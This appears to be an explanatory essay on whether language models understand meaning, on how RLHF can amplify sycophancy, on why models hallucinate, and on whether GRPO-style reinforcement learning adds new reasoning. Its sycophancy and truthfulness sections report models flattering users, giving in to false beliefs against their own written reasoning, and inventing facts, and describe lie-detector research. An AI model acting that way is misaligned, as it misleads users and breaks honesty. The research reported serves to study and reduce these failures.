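The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of that kind of sensitivity is enough for meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. On this account, to understand an expression is to recover the intention behind it.

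They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A describes a home-made coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it, the octopus can offer only vague praise. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

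The argument has three premises:

1. A language model learns from form alone.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Nobody can work out that relation from form alone.

If all three are true, the model doesn't learn meaning. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that also contained a suitable connection to the world.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story is a poor guide to which questions a model will fail. Their success doesn't refute the argument, because people have written a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. Bender and Koller's deeper claim is that the octopus understands nothing even when its replies succeed, because A is the one who makes sense of them. Someone with an ability account of understanding would disagree once the replies succeeded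 across a wide enough range of cases. So the argument depends on a definition of meaning that they need not accept.

The following year, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its best-known name. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Lin points out that this was one part of a broader critique, which also covered the size of the models, the origin of their data and the harm that human-like synthetic text can do. Those concerns can be justified whether or not the models understand anything.

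### Simple objectives and complex results

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a network trained only to predict the next word could develop complex internal processes because they help it to predict text. People who compare models to parrots often assume that such a system must work in a simple way. But evolution, Keller and Eisenmann point out, selects for little more than survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds because these behaviours help. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner make the related point that a system may have a cognitive capacity even if someone can also describe its workings in much simpler terms.

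The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective doesn't imply simple processing, but it doesn't show that the processing in language models is complex. Evolution also produced bacteria, and the old, simple counting models were also built to predict the next word. Experiments on a particular network's internal activity are needed to find out whether it has developed anything more elaborate.

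The two processes also differ in what they reward. Natural selection depends on how an animal deals with real food, predators and mates, so whatever goes on in its head has to work in the world, whereas pretraining depends on how well a prediction fits a text. Bender and Koller could accept that predicting text produces very complex processing and still hold that none of it concerns bears. The comparison counters the claim that models are too simple to understand, but it does not refute any of the octopus argument's three premises.

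McCoy and colleagues draw a different lesson from evolution, which is that past pressures can leave a system with faults that make no sense in its present use. Humans are prone to back pain partly because their ancestors' spines evolved for walking on four legs, and their taste for fatty food dates from a time when such food was scarce. Both lessons can be true of the same network, which may have sophisticated abilities and still make errors such as turning "owls" into "own".

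### How a word could reach the world

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), challenge the premise that models learn from form alone. They draw on a view of reference that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community of speakers, some of whom could identify the trees. If ants happened to trace the letters "elm" in the sand, they would not be referring to anything. Training text is more like Putnam's speech than the ants' tracks, because people wrote it using words that already referred to things. A model that learns from this text may therefore refer to elms when it uses the word "elm", even though it has never seen one.

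Whether it does depends on what it takes to belong to a speech community. A real parrot that repeats "elm" presumably doesn't belong, and on many accounts a speaker must intend to use the word as others do. It's unclear whether a language model can have that intention. Even if it can, reference requires very little knowledge, as Putnam's own case shows. A model's words could refer to elms while the model understood almost nothing about them, so this reply does more to answer the octopus argument than to show that models understand.

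Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead reject the premise that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns, and knowing what "Tuesday" means is mostly knowing how it relates to other days, to weeks and to appointments. Text contains a lot of information about such relations. Schüle traces the use of word vectors to an old idea in linguistics that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, researchers can't determine whether a model has a concept from its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

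Stevan Harnad had raised the standard objection to this kind of view in 1990, calling it the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought some basic words must get their meaning from the ability to recognise things through the senses. Other words can then build on these, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

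A defender of conceptual roles can reply that a large language contains so many relations between words that they fit the world in only one way. That may be true, but a drawing can match a coastline by accident without being a map of it. Harnad's question is what makes a network's internal state *about* elms, beyond its relations to other states resembling the relations of elms to other things.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer an answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They use theories of representation on which a state is about elms if it carries information about elms and was selected for doing so. Similarly, the heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts persisted by pumping it. They argue that some language models meet this condition, especially those trained further on people's ratings. Raters can favour an answer because it is true of the world,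 and training then strengthens whatever inside the network produced it. Because this training involves a standard beyond the form of the text, Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Mandelkern and Linzen, deny that models learn from form alone.

Schüle doubts that such training matters much to meaning, because earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities without it. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a later stage of training could give a state a new function even if it hardly changed what the state does. In the same way, a stone becomes a doorstop when someone keeps it to hold a door open, even though its shape stays the same. A more serious difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière is that raters can only reward what seems true to them.

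### Does understanding need a body?

Some critics think that the missing connection to the world requires a body. One version of this demand is about information, and there is direct evidence on it. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could say that a person who read the label would expect chocolate. When the story made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognise that the person would see the popcorn. Later researchers could remove many errors of this type by stating in the text what a transparent bag lets someone see. The model had failed partly because it didn't connect "transparent" with seeing, and the added text supplied that connection.

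People who are blind from birth also learn much about colours from what others say. But they have other senses and a lifetime of acting in the world, so their case shows only that someone can understand particular words without the matching experience, not that someone could learn every word that way.

The other version holds that experience through a living body is part of understanding. Lin credits models with functional understanding in some areas, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but says that they lack the embodiment and continuous learning that could support the human, experiential kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things. It isn't sufficient because a robot with a camera could still produce sentences unrelated to what the camera recorded.

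### Causes and passive data

Even perfect information about which things occur together might not show what causes what. Keller and Eisenmann cite a definition of understanding that requires causal knowledge, and the worry that nobody can get such knowledge from correlations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best-known source of this worry. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, quotes him as saying that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting".

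Suppose that half of all patients take a herb, and that 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 20% of the rest. If the herb causes the difference, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. But perhaps only people with a mild illness are well enough to pick the herb, and those who recovered would have done so without it. In that case, giving it to everyone would leave the rate at 50%. Both explanations predict the same records, so fitting the records, however powerful the method, cannot show which is correct without further assumptions. An experiment that assigned the herb at random could show whether it causes recovery.

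A language model trained only on text has more to learn from than someone with only those records, because the text includes reports of experiments. If doctors report that they assigned the herb at random and it made no difference, a reader can learn a causal fact without treating any patients. This is how most people learned that smoking causes cancer. Pearl's point applies to passively observing the patients, but not to reading text that describes interventions and their results.

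Learning to repeat a causal claim is still different from being able to use it in a new case. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) proposes that language models determine causal structure in text by a form of induction that looks for what does and does not make a difference to an outcome. If this is right, models do more than record which words occur together. But a word can help predict later words without naming a cause of the events they describe. For example, "umbrella" may raise the probability of "rain" later in a passage, although umbrellas do not cause rain.

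Bishop agrees that deep learning has failed to produce understanding but thinks Pearl has the wrong remedy. He believes no computation can understand anything, partly because of John Searle's Chinese room argument. If Bishop is right, neither better data about causes nor a different training objective would help. His argument would apply equally to a program that had learned by running experiments, so it doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

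### Images, tools and action

Many current models no longer fit the description of the octopus. As Keller and Eisenmann note, many of the most powerful ones also process images, sound or video, which they turn into tokens. A photograph of an elm depends on the elm itself, not only on what somebody wrote about it. Models trained on such data therefore do not learn from form alone, and by Bender and Koller's own concession they could learn some meaning. How much they learn depends on how well training connects the words with the pictures.

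That connection can be weak when a picture is surprising. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports tests on images that contradict common knowledge, as a picture of a five-legged dog would. When two models had to count things in such images, they gave many of the correct answers a probability close to zero. The probability rose sharply when the input included 16 worked examples. So the models could use what was in the picture, but without examples they often relied on expectations from training, much as GPT-4 did with the owl.

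Tools provide another connection. A model that can search a database or run a program receives results that nobody wrote in advance. Reading these results while in use doesn't change the model's weights, but training on them does. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained on the text of computer programs, without ever seeing what they do, could not learn to carry them out. A model that writes and runs programs during training, and has its weights adjusted according to the outcome, is no longer in that situation. It can also change one line and see what difference that makes, which is the kind of intervention that Pearl's herb gatherers lacked. This works well for code because a computer can check the outcome at once. Most of what people write about can't be checked this way, so developers often rely on human judgement instead.

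## Learning from people's ratings, and the question of truth

A base model continues text, so when asked for the capital of Australia, it may write another quiz question instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests with good answers, using the same next-token loss as before. For many requests, though, nobody can write down the one right answer, but people can more easily judge which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgements into a training signal.

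### From comparisons to a score

RLHF begins with comparisons. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits the choices people made. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. The loss is the same as in next-token prediction, with the person's choice in place of the next token. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and a training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

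In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers. But the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared, and the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

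average reward − (1/β) × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model would agree 20% of the time and correct the user 80% of the time. If the reward model gives agreement a score of 2 and correction a score of 1, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and training with β = 3 raises it to about 83%. If the scores were swapped, training would make agreement rarer.

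Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another AI system can also judge the answers by comparing them according to written principles, an approach the company Anthropic calls constitutional AI. Anthropic's Claude 2 learned from people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI system's judgements of harmlessness.

### Approval and truth

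A reward model predicts which answer people will prefer. Rewarding approval reliably rewards truth only if people always recognise and prefer the true answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this with 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts to make it as persuasive as possible, so the test shows the effect of unusually persuasive answers, not how often ordinary answers mislead people.

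Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they examined. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. Assistants that could correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem often went along with a user who credited it to Sylvia Plath.

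OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release liked it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. Because the update made several changes at once, the effect of the click-based reward can't be separated from that of the others.

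People can also give high ratings to answers that are not good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who used a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than participants who used a less flattering one. Those who used the sycophantic model were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

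### Where sycophancy comes from

Ratings don't seem to be the only cause of this sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. After training on sample answers, but before any training on preferences, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its final score. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Even the base models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Next-token prediction might produce this effect, since a text that opens with an opinion often goes on to support it.

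The study doesn't fully rule out people's ratings as a cause. Many of the sample answers came from larger models that had been trained on human preferences, so the ratings may have shaped the small models indirectly.

The ratings themselves contain only a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the one with the smallest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap between the two percentages was 23.4 points in votes from an open website and −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture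 diverse values across five countries. So it matters who rates the answers and what they think they are judging.

A weak preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough, as the example with β = 3 shows. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light optimisation, agreement with false beliefs increases whenever the reward model scores it higher on average than correction (that is, when the average covariance between agreement and reward is positive). Ratings can therefore make a model more sycophantic, and probably did in the GPT-4o update, but they needn't, and sycophancy has other causes too.

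Automated judges can have the same effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. They had chosen values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Sycophancy can also increase without a change to the weights. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

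### Recent models under pressure

A model that holds its position after one objection may give in after the tenth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who holds a false belief or a stereotype and raises a new objection after each reply. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the user's view as its own, or after 25 replies. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations in which each model had given in.

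| Model | False belief, 5 replies | False belief, 25 replies | Stereotype, 5 replies | Stereotype, 25 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The false-belief figures include the 2% to 8% of cases where a model's first reply, before any pressure, failed to give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have biased its own result, although a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts. Few real users would object 24 times, but the figures for five replies describe a conversation that could easily happen.

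In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it gave in only at the twelfth reply. Its written reasoning before that reply described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. Tang and colleagues found that the written reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed in which a model gave in. They infer that the model chooses to please the user. A safer conclusion is that the correct information was available but did not determine the reply.

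### Why models make things up

Language models also produce falsehoods that no user has suggested. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

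Some falsehoods repeat mistakes in the training text, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Their clearest case is an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next thing observed will be new from the share of observations that are of things seen only once. If 10 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A guess at one of those dates is right about once in 365 times, so a base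 model should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely.

The general proof turns the language model into a judge of statements. Take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − small corrections.

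If nothing in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, the judge can be wrong about half the time, and then nearly every birthday the model produces is false.

A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly. The result applies to models that are roughly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly match actual frequencies, as pretraining encourages. In OpenAI's multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A base model can write a false date while giving it an appropriately low probability. Hallucinations aren't inevitable for every system, since a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" would produce none.

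### When guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

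"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a test's instructions state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better to say "I don't know". At 75% confidence the two options have the same average score, and above it the model should answer.

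The arithmetic correctly shows what the tests reward, but not how much of today's hallucination they cause. Developers can give credit for "I don't know" in training even if public tests don't. Ratings may add to the problem, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

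### The charge of indifference

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think "hallucination" is the wrong word for a language model's false statements, because it suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has misperceived it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they use Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which means speech produced without concern for its truth. Lying is different, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In the philosophers' view, a language model's purpose is to produce convincing text, and it produces true and false sentences by the same process.

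The birthday example supports part of this, because the model produced dates even when asked to answer only if it knew. But one process producing both true and false sentences is weak evidence of indifference to truth. A weather forecaster who cares about being right uses the same methods on the days she is right and the days she is wrong.

Being indifferent to truth does not rule out knowing or asserting things. A car dealer who will say whatever sells the car may know that the gearbox is failing, and he still makes an assertion when he tells a customer that it is fine. A critic who claims that language models assert nothing therefore needs another premise, for instance that asserting something means taking responsibility for it and that a model cannot do so. To show that they also know nothing, the critic has to look at what information they contain.

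Some of that information can be measured. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the probe was right on 94% of unambiguous test statements, using activity from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B. They conclude that a model can sometimes tell true from false even when it gives a wrong answer.

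The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had raised doubts about earlier probes of this kind, because probes trained on plain statements could fail on the same statements with "not" added. A probe that detects truth should handle both. Bürger and colleagues designed theirs to handle negation, but any such probe might still detect familiarity instead of truth, since true statements also tend to be ones that people write often and widely believe. Unambiguous statements are poorly suited to telling the two apart. A better test would use facts that most people get wrong.

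Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that accompanied sycophantic agreement with the user, then strengthened it while three models answered 20 prompts. Sycophancy scores out of 100 rose from 23 to about 50 in one model and from about 22 to 42 in another, but hardly changed in the third.

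*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false output from a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth. Its detector classifies the model's pattern of answers to a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, posed after the suspected lie. The detector was developed on GPT-3.5 under instructions to lie, but it also worked on other models and on sycophantic falsehoods. So at least some false answers are followed by detectable differences in what a model writes next.

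A model can therefore have information about what is true without using it, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with the traffic lights. It can also use such information without aiming at truth, as the car dealer does when he avoids lies the customer could easily check. If a system's aims are whatever its training selected for, preference training selects for truth only in part. In 15,000 human comparisons, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Training on those preferences rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid that limit by replacing the rater with an automatic check.

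## Learning from checked answers, and whether it adds new reasoning

A computer can compare an answer with the known solution, or run a program against tests, without human judgment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of a reward model. The language model writes solutions, a checking program scores each one, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and training makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. The method has made models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new ways of reasoning or only makes it more likely to use the ones it learned in pretraining.

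### From a check to an update

A widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and because the software draws tokens at random, the solutions differ. The training program then compares each solution's score with the average for the group:

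advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the model writes four solutions and one is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on a convention. Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 when they calculate the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.

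The program now treats the model's own solutions as training text. For each token of the correct solution, it calculates the same gradient as in next-token prediction and multiplies it by 1.73, which makes that token more likely in that context. For the incorrect solutions, it multiplies the gradient by −0.58, which makes their tokens less likely. A cap limits how much one batch of solutions can change the model. With a cap of 20%, the program stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.30 once it reaches 0.36. Many versions also include the penalty for drift that developers use when training on human ratings.

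Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. One correct solution in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, but if four are correct, each of them gets only +1. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also gives extra weight to rare failures.

If all four solutions fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. The same happens if all four succeed. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all four attempts with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so most groups of four provide no signal for that problem.

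The signal is also coarse. The checking program doesn't show the model how to solve a problem. A solution may be thousands of tokens long, and the basic version of GRPO gives every token the same advantage, even those in a mistaken step that the model later corrected. Useful steps become more likely only because, over many groups, they appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

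### DeepSeek-R1

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first model with published weights to match or surpass OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also showed that reinforcement learning could turn a base model into a strong reasoner without first training the model on worked solutions chosen for that purpose. Many other groups copied the approach.

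Many researchers took the result to mean that models can discover new ways of reasoning by trial and error, such as checking their own work or starting again with another method. AlphaGo Zero was a precedent. The program began with no examples of human play and became stronger at Go than any person by playing against itself. But a base model's training text already contains a great deal of mathematics, including passages of people correcting their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning might only have made the model imitate those passages more often.

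### A test for new ability

To separate the two possibilities, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@64 falls to 50%, because no number of attempts will solve B. With 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model does better than the trained one.

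In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n samples, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include at least one correct answer. If one of 10 samples is correct, pass@2 is 20%.

Yue and colleagues applied this test to open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on problems in mathematics, programming and interpreting diagrams. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up or moved ahead with more attempts. In one experiment, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on a set of hard competition problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. With three times as much training, pass@1 reached 28.3% and pass@256 fell to 63.9%.

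On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students, a base model solved 23 in at least one attempt. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

Some of Yue and colleagues' results don't fully support that conclusion. On an easier set of problems, the same GRPO model had a pass@256 of 97.2%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did. They also report that the base model gives a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that analysis covers only two problems.

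A base model might also reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 simpler word problems and for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear AIME case.

One of the solutions they print as correct shows why such judgements are difficult. The task is to find how many people own all four kinds of item, given the number who own each kind. The base model sets up a suitable equation, but it adds the four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so its answer, 73, is correct. The response contains real mathematical reasoning, but checking the final answer can't reveal that the model reached it partly by luck.

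Training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did widen the range of problems a small model could solve. When Yue and colleagues tested the trained model, it beat its base model at every number of attempts. A teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never write, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward what the student produces. Yue and colleagues think the contrast with Go arises because there are so many possible texts that a language model needs its pretraining to find any rewarded solutions, and that same pretraining keeps it close to the solutions it already tends to produce.

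### Why the range might shrink

It is easy to see why training fails to add solutions that a model never writes, but harder to see why it would lose any. In theory it shouldn't, because in the ideal solution described earlier for human ratings, correct answers only become more likely. With β = 3, a correct answer that starts at a probability of 1% rises to about 17%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to small groups. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight solutions contains no correct one in 92% of cases, and training on those groups does not favour the rare correct solution. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model's output less varied in general. The rare solution can therefore disappear before training has rewarded it often enough.

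Zhou tested a remedy by training the model normally only on problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, training only kept the model close to its original probabilities. The reported pass@256 rose to 73.0%, above both ordinary GRPO and the base model.

These results need independent confirmation. One of Zhou's three ordinary GRPO runs has the same pass@1 and pass@256 as Yue and colleagues' run on both sets of problems, to the decimal, although Zhou's own runs differ from one another by up to two points. Zhou also reports more problems lost from the most vulnerable group (654) than from the whole set (201). The argument about small groups doesn't depend on these figures, because it follows from the arithmetic of GRPO and the fact that all problems share the same weights. But the experiment adds little evidence that this is the main cause.

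### Adding a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim to have moved models beyond the limits that Yue and colleagues found. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, 10 that it had rarely solved and 10 that it had never solved. After that they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and they repeated the whole procedure three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

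The procedure addresses groups in which every attempt fails. After learning a few steps from a teacher, a model may start to succeed occasionally, and GRPO can then reward those successes. But Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

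The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, but another team measured 20% for the base version of that model. If Cai's set-up prevented models from finishing their answers or presenting them properly, part of the gain may come from getting past that problem.

### What the trained model does differently

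Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who measured the 20%, also examined the solutions themselves in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, the training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then combined the two models. At each point in a solution, the program compared the models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. The base model wrote the next token if these agreed; otherwise, the program used the trained model's choice. The program used the trained model's choice at only about 4% of positions, yet the combination solved 18.4% of the problems at the first attempt, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. With only 120 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 77% to 109%.

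The few borrowed tokens had large effects because the base model continued from each one. Together, the two models wrote solutions nearly twice as long as the base model's own. In one solution, the base model added two numbers to get 809, then the trained model inserted "Wait", which led to a check for cases counted twice.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to produce the gain by simpler means:

| How the solutions were written | Solved at first attempt (%) |
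|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7 |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" gave 35% of the gain. A fixed rule for inserting "Wait" made the base model worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words, not expressions of doubt. The trained model seems to have learned which continuation suits a particular point in a solution, and no simple habit of phrasing explains most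 of its advantage.

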